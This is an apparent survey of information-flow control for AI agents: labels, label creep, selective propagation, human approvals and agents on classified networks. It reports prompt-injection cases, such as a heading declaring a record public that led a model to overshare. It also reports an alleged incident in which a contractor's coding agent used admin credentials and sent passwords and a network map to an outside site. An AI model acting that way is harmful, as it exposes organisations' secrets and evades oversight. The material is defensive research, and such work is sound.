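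Policies take work in every system. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL needed 28 policies for tools that change or send something and 46 rules for labelling the results of other tools to cover AgentDojo's four simulated settings. Willison notes that CaMeL's designers list the burden of writing and maintaining policies among its limitations. Girrens and Wang write that separate policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels cannot, but that security then depends on every policy being correct.

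Flowsh's configuration is shorter because it lists files and destinations instead of describing each tool. But a company still has to supply the labels. Kim and colleagues set them by hand to suit each office task, listing the coworkers or team allowed to read each project folder. A company with thousands of folders would have to derive those lists from its existing permissions, which may already be too broad, or from sensitivity labels, which many of its files lack.

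## Labels that only rise: measurements of the cost and ways to lower a label

Suppose the lawyer asks the agent to copy the date of the board vote from the acquisition report into the lawyer's private calendar, and to email the outside consultant a train timetable, a public file on the company's server. The agent reads both files into its context, and a policy engine requires every recipient to be in the context's reader set.

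| Step | Who may read the context afterwards | Engine's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Everyone | No call to check |
| The agent opens the acquisition report | {finance, legal} | Allowed |
| It adds the vote to the lawyer's calendar | {finance, legal} | Allowed |
| It opens the timetable | {finance, legal} | Allowed |
| It emails the timetable to the consultant | {finance, legal} | Denied |

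The email contains nothing from the report, and the engine would have allowed it if the agent had done the errands in the opposite order. Reading more data cannot unblock the email, because joining labels never adds permitted readers. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that in their own system no sequence of further reads will unblock a call that the engine has blocked because of its recipients. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, warn that label creep can continue until all data carries every label, which makes tracking labels useless.

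### How far the arrangement of agents helps

An organisation can divide work among several agents so that one agent reading restricted material does not affect the rest. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulator with no language model. In the main experiments, a task consists of 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of earlier ones. The simulator assigns the calls at random to five agents, marks some calls as sensitive, and runs each task in many possible orders. An agent that makes a sensitive call takes a high label and passes it to any agent that receives its results. The simulator has no way to lower a label, so an agent with a high label keeps it for the rest of the task.

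The researchers compared several ways of connecting the agents. In a mesh, every agent can message every other. In a ring, each agent can message two neighbours. In a star, a coordinator relays all messages, and in a hierarchy, managers and a supervisor do so. As a baseline, they linked only the agents that needed one another's results for the task. They defined utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduce the high label or run under it.

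With four sensitive calls, the loss exceeded the baseline by about 5 percentage points in the star, 4 in the hierarchy and 3 in the ring. The loss in the mesh matched the baseline. The difference comes from relaying. Once a star's coordinator has passed on one restricted result, its own label is high, and so is the label on whatever it relays next.

Across nine arrangements, the Spearman correlation between loss and density (the share of possible direct links that exist) reached −0.96. Denser networks therefore almost always had lower losses, but the correlation doesn't measure how much lower, because it compares only rankings.

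The organisation has to monitor every direct link, and a mesh grows from 10 links with five agents to 190 with 20. Adding agents did reduce the loss, because each has a separate context. Some sparser networks were a reasonable compromise. A random network with about 30% of the possible links performed almost as well as the mesh.

Confining the sensitive calls to a few agents reduced the loss in every arrangement. It helped the baseline more than the less connected arrangements, so the gap between them widened. A company could confine calls this way by letting only one agent open files from finance and legal.

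Gregory and colleagues conclude that design can reduce the loss but cannot prevent it, so agent systems also need a safe way to lower labels. Their definition of loss partly guarantees this result. If four of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 20% in any arrangement, because those four calls count towards it. The measure would also count emailing a summary of the acquisition report to finance as a loss, even though finance staff may read it. It doesn't record whether a rule would have blocked a call or whether the task would have failed. The figure is best understood as an upper limit on the share of calls that a two-level policy could block.

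The simulator has only two labels, so it also cannot represent how the set of permitted readers shrinks as an agent combines sources from different departments. The tasks were random graphs, and the researchers plan to test real workloads next.

### Setting a restricted read aside

An agent can also create a separate context for a single step. In APPA, it can start a "child branch", which begins with a copy of the agent's context and label. In the timetable example, the child would open the acquisition report, add the vote to the lawyer's calendar and then end. The software discards the child's context, so the main context keeps its label and the agent can email the timetable to the consultant.

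The child context has to inherit the main context's existing label. Otherwise an agent that had already read the report could start a child with an unrestricted label and have it send out what the agent knew. Any result the child returns keeps its own label, and the main context takes on that label when it accepts the result. Discarding the child context does not undo its actions, so the calendar entry remains.

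Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate scenarios in which labels accumulate over many steps. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of runs. Completion fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the system's suggestions for resolving a blocked call. No attack succeeded against any of these versions.

These results measure the disruption from rising labels more directly than the simulator does, because they count unfinished work. However, the scenarios deliberately stress this part of the design, so there should be less disruption on an ordinary working day.

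### Passing on only the labels that mattered

Child branches help when the agent knows in advance that a read will be a problem. Selective propagation instead tries to determine afterwards which inputs an output needed. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed a version with four steps:

1. The model writes an output y from the prompt x and all the documents C.
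2. For each less restrictive label L, the software keeps only the documents that L permits, and measures how likely the model would have been to write y from those alone.
3. It chooses a label for which y remains nearly as likely.
4. The model writes a new output from the kept documents only. The software discards y and gives the new output the label L.

The comparison in step 2 uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. Lower values mean that the model finds the text more natural. If C(L) is the set of kept documents, L passes when

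perplexity(y given x and C(L)) − perplexity(y given x and C) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. Suppose the email about trains has a perplexity of 1.3 when the model sees both files, 1.4 without the report, and 9 without the timetable. With λ at 0.2, the software can drop the report but not the timetable. The model then rewrites the email from the timetable alone, and the engine lets it go to the consultant.

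The researchers tested this with two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. In one dataset, each question came with 14 documents, each with a different label, giving 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right answer for 86% of questions. Another dataset contained 40 short conversations with an agent, and a less restrictive label was possible in 20 of them. The method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Simply asking the models which documents had mattered found it in 9 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one.

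News articles were harder. The smaller model relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible, and the larger one in 39%. In about a fifth of the cases where the method relaxed a label, it dropped an article needed for the answer.

In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener picks out the parts of the agent's history that are relevant to the next step before the agent takes it. The software joins the labels of those parts and redacts everything more restrictive than the join. The model then proposes its next tool call from what remains. If the call would still break a rule, the software asks the user. One version of the screener is a second language model, and the other is a small network trained on attention scores, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of its input.

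This avoids the search through possible labels, which can require many extra model calls. It still roughly doubled the running time on AgentDojo's banking tasks, from 4.4 seconds to between 8.7 and 9.7.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, it reduced task completion by 10% with the model as screener and 7.4% with the attention network. On the Slack tasks, completion fell to 22% and 33% respectively, because many of those tasks require an agent to read an untrusted web page and act on it. The researchers skipped every suspicious call in this test, so completion would have been higher if a user had approved some of them.

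For privacy, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving shopping, flights and payments. They compared RTBAS with two extreme policies.

| Policy | Asked the user without need | Hid private data that the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0% | 51% |
| Ask before every call | 30% | 0% |
| RTBAS with a model as screener | 8% | 11% |
| RTBAS with the attention network | 16% | 11% |

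RTBAS avoided most of the unnecessary questions, but it sometimes withheld a detail that the user would have wanted it to use, such as a card number. It treats unlabelled text as public and trusted, so it would fail to protect an acquisition report that nobody had labelled.

### Whether an estimate can support a guarantee

In both systems, a model or a statistical measure judges which inputs mattered, and an attacker may be able to mislead it. A hostile document could make the report seem irrelevant to a message about a price it contains. The price would still stay out of the message, because the model writes the final version without the report. The guarantee comes from removing the restricted text and generating again, so a wrong estimate makes the new output worse or leaves its label too strict.

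Siddiqui and colleagues note that an attacker could still add distracting, untrusted text that prevents the software from finding a better label. The agent would then remain blocked, though no data would escape.

Their guarantee also has a gap. The software reads the restricted documents to decide which ones to drop, so the decision can depend on their contents. If the consultant receives a message only when the software judges the report irrelevant, the message's arrival may reveal something about the report. Each decision reveals little when there are few labels to choose from, but noninterference would forbid even a small leak.

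If the software knows the recipient from the start, it can close this gap by giving the model only what the recipient may read, which requires no estimate. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend this shortcut whenever the required label is known in advance.

Regenerating every output costs time, so it is tempting to keep the original output and delete the labels that seem not to have mattered. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, show why this cannot give the same assurance. They prove that an input may decide the output even if the model pays it very little attention. Two other common tests also fail in predictable cases:

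- **Testing small changes.** When a model is nearly certain of its answer, slightly changing the input hardly affects the answer's probability. A confident "yes" to whether the board approved the deal could therefore seem independent of the minutes that record the vote.
- **Removing one input.** If the price appears in both the report and an email, removing either leaves the answer unchanged, and the test could conclude that neither mattered.

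Sightline therefore offers a statistical guarantee that it will miss no more than a chosen share of real flows on average. It learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used an input, then sets a threshold to meet that guarantee. On tool calls from an AgentDojo agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real flows, averaged over episodes. The attention measure from RTBAS, calibrated in the same way, removed at most 15.7% of the unnecessary labels.

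A 3.9% miss rate may be acceptable when searching a log for likely leaks, but it is harder to accept when deciding whether an agent may email a restricted report. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data, and an attacker has an incentive to produce cases that don't. Sightline let none of 34 attack calls past an integrity rule, but these were replays of AgentDojo attacks, which were not designed to fool it.

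*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents an auditor that reconstructs flows after an agent has finished. On 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. An organisation could use such a tool to investigate an incident, or to find out where its labels are too strict, without letting the tool release anything.

Lowering labels may bring only a modest gain for a single model call. In prompts from more than 2,000 groups of related open-source projects, Xu and colleagues found that only 12% to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output, so joining all the labels was right for most inputs. The losses grow in long agent sessions, where an input that mattered in the first call can restrict every later call.

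### Who may lower a label

Some outputs actually contain restricted information that an organisation wants to release. Estimates of influence cannot help with these, so a person or system has to authorise an exception.

| Who decides | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Gives the same answer every time | Covers only cases that somebody foresaw |
| A model | Can judge new wording | An attacker may persuade it |
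| The user | Knows what the task is for | May be tired, or lack the authority |
| The original source | Has the authority | May be slow to reply |

A fixed rule works best for small, predictable pieces of information. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lets a model propose a value such as a time interval, but trusted code has to check it and issue a release for one destination. Suppose the lawyer's agent works out a meeting time from a calendar that includes the board vote. A rule could let it send the consultant "Tuesday, 10 to 12" and reject any explanation of why Wednesday is impossible. As with FIDES's typed answers, the format limits how much the consultant learns, but someone still has to decide whether free times are safe to share.

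A model can handle a message that no rule anticipated, as FlowSeal's reviewer does. *Causality Laundering* (2026) requires anything that relaxes a restriction to be outside the agent model's trust boundary and to resist manipulation. Running a second model separately helps with the first requirement, but that model still has to read text that an attacker may have shaped.

APPA limits the damage from a bad decision. The organisation can let a rule, a person or a model approve exceptions, and states in advance which recipients each may approve. An approval covers one exact call and leaves the context's label unchanged. If a reviewing model has authority only over recipients inside the company, an attacker who persuades it still cannot get an email to the consultant approved.

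*Agent libOS* (2026) describes similar precautions for human approval. An approval applies once, to specific content going to a specific destination before a deadline. If the agent changes the text after the lawyer agrees, the approval no longer applies. Permanently lowering the label on a stored item requires a separate permission from the host software, which the model cannot request through its memory tools.

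In FlowSeal, by contrast, a request for access can update the label on the record itself, according to Shim and colleagues. This saves people from answering the same question repeatedly, but it suits continuing access better than a single disclosure. If the head of finance agrees to let the consultant see one paragraph of the report, an approval for one message fits better.

### How many approvals a planner can save

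Asking a person each time is practical only if the agent rarely needs to ask. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that different agents needed on AgentDojo. Prudentia plans around the labels and rules, and it can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data before reading it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate calls.

The table gives the total number of approvals in one pass through the benchmark, counting only the tasks that each agent completed.

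| Agent | Approvals, o4-mini | Approvals, GPT-5 | Tasks completed, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, asks before every consequential call | 48.6 | 52.0 | 72.3% |
| Basic agent, asks only when a flow check fails | 34.6 | 40.4 | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 36.8 | 41.3 | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 19.2 | 7.3 | 80.0% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed. Its advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, it needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES only 7.8, although FIDES also completed fewer tasks. Prudentia's planning also uses more text. With GPT-4o, an average office task cost 3.9 cents for Prudentia, 1.7 cents for FIDES and 1.0 cents for the basic agent with flow checks.

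These savings would probably be smaller for confidentiality markings, because the tests reused the FIDES policy that exempts messages sent from a trusted context. A company that enforced reader sets on every message would need extra approvals.

Vouching for data doesn't help here either, because it raises the data's integrity but doesn't change its reader set. Kolluri and colleagues considered adding an equivalent for confidentiality that would let a user permanently lower a document's label. They decided against it because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so a person should judge each call.

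That choice keeps each decision narrow but produces more of them, and people stop reading requests they see too often. The study did not test this effect and assumed that a person would approve the calls needed for a successful task and stop those caused by an attack. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts may reflect mostly harmless requests, careless approval or both.

A good planner asks less often by removing the routine requests, so a larger share of the remaining ones may deserve a refusal. Someone who has learned to click "approve" on harmless requests may be slow to adjust.

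A request therefore has to include enough information for the user to decide. The lawyer learns very little from "Allow send_email?" A better request would name the consultant, show the exact text, and identify finance's report as the source of the restriction. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, because an attacker who writes part of the message cannot alter those. Christodorescu and colleagues are more doubtful about relying on frequent confirmations, because users may lack the expertise or patience to judge them.

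### Releasing someone else's information

Even a careful user may have no right to approve the release. Most of the private data in the RTBAS tests, such as a card number or a home address, belonged to the user. A person can decide to give an airline their own passport number, but the lawyer has no right to release finance's report.

Approval requests should therefore go to whoever imposed the restriction. For a summary drawn from both the acquisition report and the supplier contract, the software should ask finance and procurement for approval. APPA can require several approvals for one call, but the labels have to keep each owner's restriction separate, as Myers's labels do.

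The same applies between organisations. When TLP requires the source's permission, showing an analyst an "approve" button would make a breach look authorised. The software could instead draft a request to the source and hold the message until the source replies.

Waiting for a source's permission may be impractical during an attack, when a warning becomes less useful every hour. Sources can reduce the delay by giving permission in advance, for example in a note that lets recipients share malicious web addresses with their clients, but not the victim's name. The recipient's software could turn that note into a fixed rule, and a model could help find the addresses. This would make the decision quick, and the source would still have authorized it.

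A source can also release information by publishing it. Once finance announces the acquisition, the agent can answer the consultant's questions from the press release. With selective propagation, the software could drop the restricted report from the context and label the answer public, like the press release, so nobody would have to approve the email.

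## Agents on classified government networks

Governments seldom trust one shared computer to keep SECRET and UNCLASSIFIED files apart, so they mostly give each classification level its own network and require everyone who uses it to hold clearance for that level. The US Defense Department, for instance, has one network for unclassified information, called NIPRNet, another for information up to SECRET, and another for TOP SECRET. If an agent on the SECRET network follows a hidden instruction to post a report on a public website, the attempt fails because that network has no connection to the website.

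### Separate networks and the transfer points between them

Staff still have to move some data between networks, which they do through a few controlled points. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) lists several kinds. A data diode is hardware that passes data in one direction only. In a review queue, people read each file before it moves. A cross-domain solution is an approved system that inspects files and passes on those that meet its rules. Copying an unclassified weather forecast up to the SECRET network leaks nothing, but before staff copy anything down, somebody has to establish that it contains no secrets, or declassify it.

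For an agent, network separation works like a very coarse label tracker. Everything on the SECRET network counts as SECRET, including whatever a model writes there, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on software that follows the label through a context, a shell command or a stored note. If the model runs on the network's own computers, its provider never receives the text, which avoids the question that TLP leaves open.

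Label creep begins as soon as an agent writes something on a classified network, because the output is handled at the network's level even if its content is unclassified. If an agent on the SECRET network drafts a canteen menu, a reviewer must release it before anyone can use it on NIPRNet, the unclassified network. Agents write faster than people can review, so using more agents is likely to lead to longer queues or hastier checks. Automated inspection is weakest on summaries because they put the same facts in new words.

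### Which models run on which networks

The Defense Department rates cloud environments by "Impact Level", according to the information they may hold.

| Impact Level | Information | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sensitive but unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, through the GenAI.mil portal |
| 6 | Up to SECRET | Products of eight approved companies |
| 7 | The most highly classified | Products of the same eight companies |

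GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. A contract dispute kept Anthropic's Claude off the portal because the company wanted to bar its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons.

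In May 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the War Department, approved eight companies for classified work. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that the announcements did not say when the models would be available, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that it was unclear how the department would use them. Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks by then. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the move to other companies' models was about 90% complete, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

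The War Department counted 1.3 million users of the unclassified portal in the portal's first five months, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports the newer figure from the department's top AI officer. It is less clear how much these users delegate to agents. The May release counts "hundreds of thousands of agents", but an unnamed official told Vincent in September that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, connect it to other software or use it in their inbox. The release may count saved assistants that only answer questions. These limits also provide some security, because an assistant that cannot send mail has fewer places to send information.

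An Impact Level limits what information may enter an environment but doesn't determine which of its users may read a model's output there.

### The contractor's agent on NIPRNet

NIPRNet holds no classified information, and it connects to the internet. On 29 October 2026 Vittoria Elliott reported in *WIRED* that a contractor employed by Accenture, a consulting company, had connected a sensitive system on NIPRNet to a personal Claude Code account. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), meaning sensitive material that officials must review before release. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Elliott's report, which relies on unnamed sources.

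According to those sources, the contractor gave the agent their own login so it could write code and set up cloud servers. The login had administrator rights and let the agent bypass the usual sign-in checks. The agent ran on the network for two months. While using the internet for its work, it appears to have sent login details, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. *WIRED* did not name the site, but reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged it as high risk because of a flaw that could let attackers steer coding agents into stealing credentials.

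Accenture says the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", but did not say who investigated them. The Defense Department declined to comment on its systems. The sources say Accenture did not initially report the incident to the government, although contractors must report such incidents within 72 hours. Accenture maintains it met all its obligations.

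The Chinese news site iFeng (2026), citing the same *WIRED* report in *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故*, writes that nobody has established whether the website kept the data, and that there is no evidence that hackers entered classified systems. The allegations also don't include the theft of CUI documents. But Claude Code normally sends its context to models that Anthropic hosts, so any CUI the agent read would probably have left the network that way before the agent contacted any website.

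If the sources are right, authentication failed first, because the system could not distinguish the agent from the contractor whose login it used. Control over outgoing traffic failed next, since the agent could reach a site already flagged as dangerous. A list of permitted destinations could have blocked both that site and the connection to Anthropic. A check for CUI labels might have missed the passwords, because people seldom mark passwords as they do documents. A policy engine inside an approved agent would not have helped, since the contractor brought a different agent.

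Staff have a reason to do this. The official who described GenAI.mil's limits told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. According to iFeng, the founder of the Washington consultancy Hunter Strategy thinks employers are under pressure too, because the government wants faster and cheaper work but a company that admits a security incident may lose its contract.

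The incident could also affect the isolated networks, because developers test some code on NIPRNet before moving it to networks that handle classified information. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, warned that someone with the leaked logins could plant a backdoor in that code, and that the government's automated code tests might not recognise a deliberate one. Confidentiality rules permit this upward transfer because it discloses no classified information. Biba's integrity rules would forbid it until someone had established that the code was trustworthy.

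### Compartments and need-to-know

Clearance for a network does not entitle a person to everything on it. Suppose an analyst on the SECRET network belongs to project ATLAS but not to project BOREAL. If the agent runs under the analyst's account, ordinary file permissions keep BOREAL's reports out of its context. If it runs under a shared account that can open both projects' files, its answers to the analyst may include information from BOREAL's reports.

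Running an agent under the right account controls only what it can read. A colleague who belongs to both ATLAS and BOREAL might ask an agent to summarize the two projects' reports together and post the summary to the ATLAS team. The summary's label is (SECRET, {ATLAS, BOREAL}), so most of the team isn't allowed to read it. Because the post stays on the SECRET network, no transfer point inspects it. Preventing this leak takes the same label propagation and recipient checks that a company needs, with compartments in place of departments.

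As with TLP:AMBER, need-to-know also depends on people's current work, and compartments cover only the part of it that an organisation has written down.

### Facts that deserve a higher marking together

Label propagation usually errs by being too strict, but it can be too lenient when facts are combined. In Williams's example, the locations of hazardous materials may be CUI, and so may the weaknesses of the buildings that store them, but a list that matches the two could deserve a classified marking.

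The join cannot produce that marking. Joining a label with itself returns the same label, so CUI ⊕ CUI = CUI, and a summary of a thousand CUI documents would still be marked CUI. The join is therefore only a lower bound on the correct marking. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference doesn't help, because it doesn't cover secrets that people infer from facts they are allowed to see.

An organisation could add a rule for combinations it can foresee. For example, it might tag documents LOCATION or WEAKNESS and treat any context that contains both as SECRET. On NIPRNet, which may not hold secret information, the software would have to block the second document before the agent read it, because reading both might create a secret on the network. The software would also have to keep a record of the tags between sessions, or the agent could read about locations in one session and weaknesses in another.

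A model could look for combinations of facts that nobody foresaw. If it can raise markings but not lower them, a false alarm would delay work, and a missed combination would leave the existing marking in place. This check would be most useful for agents, which can gather in minutes scattered facts that a person might never have put together.

### An AI system that assigns markings

All of these checks rely on markings that somebody chose. US practice distinguishes original classification, the first decision that information needs protection, from derivative classification, in which a writer carries existing markings over to a new document. Label propagation is a mechanical form of derivative classification. Original classification has been the responsibility of designated officials.

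On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of automated classification to begin within six months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. That phrase could mean that ACME would make the decisions or that it would record decisions officials make. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models it would use.

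An Air Force notice in August described serious faults in the existing process: hundreds of officials working with outdated programs, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could help, and that most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for a wrong marking to be worrying. But he warned that a system could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together secrets from separate releases.

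Small error rates matter at this scale. Marking 0.5% of the backlog too low would affect 700,000 pages. Officials also make mistakes, so a fair trial would compare their error rate with ACME's, counting markings that are too low separately from those that are too high. It should also check whether the errors share a pattern. Different officials make different mistakes, but one system may repeat the same mistake in every similar document, and an adversary who discovers the pattern can look for other documents with that mistake.

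Someone could also manipulate a classifying model by adding text to a report. In Mahapatra's experiment, a heading that declared a record public made Claude Sonnet 5 far more likely to share it. A similar statement in a report might lead the classifying model to mark it too low. Every downstream policy engine would then let the report through, even if it worked as designed.

FIDES's integrity labels suggest that if an untrusted person could have written part of a document, a marking that a model chose after reading it is also untrusted and should not authorise a release. The model could raise markings by itself, but an official would have to approve any reduction. New documents would start at the classification level of their network. These rules would protect secrets but do little about over-classification, which Feinberg wants to reduce. To fix that without an official's approval, a system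 would need the power to lower markings, and its mistakes could then release secrets.

### enclawed: security levels in an assistant's software

Metere's enclawed is a modified version of the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw for organisations that handle regulated or classified data. It applies Bell and LaPadula's rules inside the assistant. Each label has a numeric level, a set of compartments and a set of limits on release, such as which countries may receive the information. The test for whether one label dominates another compares only levels and compartments, so a separate mechanism must stop an ally with the right clearance from reading a report restricted to Americans.

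An organisation can define its own levels or choose one of five ready-made lists. The US government list runs from UNCLASSIFIED through CUI, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET to TOP SECRET//SCI (sensitive compartmented information). Ranking SCI as the top level is a simplification, because SCI consists of compartments, and some of it is only SECRET.

The software has an open mode, which mostly warns about violations, and a strict mode, which blocks them. In strict mode it uses only models on local computers, contacts only approved network addresses and refuses add-on modules without an approved signature. It also keeps a tamper-evident log. Metere first deleted 78 modules for cloud services so that nobody could switch them on, but later restored them and relied on the signature check. This made the software easier to maintain but gave up some of the certainty of separate networks, where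 a forbidden route does not exist.

All 356 tests pass, including 95 simulated attacks such as forged signatures and attempts to bypass the network controls. Writing the tests exposed faults, including one that would have let a hostile module replace the network guard and another that let code change a label's compartments after the label was created. The tests check the software's components but do not measure how much useful work an agent completes under the rules.

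Metere is frank about the limits:

- **Identity.** Nothing ties a clearance to a real person. The design assumes a single user with the organisation's highest clearance, so it does not settle what two analysts in different compartments may see.
- **Outgoing text.** A scanner looks for known markings, passwords and personal data, but it misses paraphrases. The paper defines the join without describing how a document's label would follow its contents through the model into a summary.
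- **Other programs.** The network guard does not cover separate programs that the assistant starts. The attack on Claude Code used one, ping, so an organisation also needs controls in the operating system.
- **Transfers.** enclawed is not an approved cross-domain solution, and an organisation has to supply its own.

These gaps make enclawed a possible extra layer inside a separate network, but not a replacement for one.

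### Models trained on marked data

An organisation might train a model on its classified files so that it can answer questions about their subject. Training computes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, from those files. Under Denning's rule, the weights take the join of the files' labels. This precaution is reasonable because models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. A model trained on SECRET reports from ATLAS and BOREAL should therefore stay on the SECRET network, and only people in both projects should use it. Every answer's label starts at (SECRET, {ATLAS, BOREAL}), even if the agent has opened no files.

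*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes two ways to avoid this, using NATO's classification levels. In the first, the model is not trained on restricted documents. Instead, software searches a document store for material relevant to each question and filters the results by the user's role and clearance before passing them to the model.

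The second trains a separate expert model for each combination of role and level. With four roles and five levels, including unclassified, that makes 20 experts. A router chooses which experts answer, and software gives a score of zero to any expert the user is not allowed to consult. Özgür and Uygun reported no experiments, but Jayaraman and colleagues later tested a related idea by training separate parts of a model for different credentials.

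The document store is easier to maintain because an administrator can change a report's label at once when an official reclassifies it, whereas an expert trained on the report may need retraining. But the filter controls only reading, so the answer still needs a label before the agent sends it to a colleague.

Separate experts let a model learn from restricted material, but an answer that draws on several experts must carry the join of their labels. The router also needs a label if it was trained on restricted files, because its choice among permitted experts could reflect what those files contain. An expert trained on thousands of CONFIDENTIAL documents may combine facts that together warrant a SECRET marking, even though the join of its training labels is only CONFIDENTIAL.
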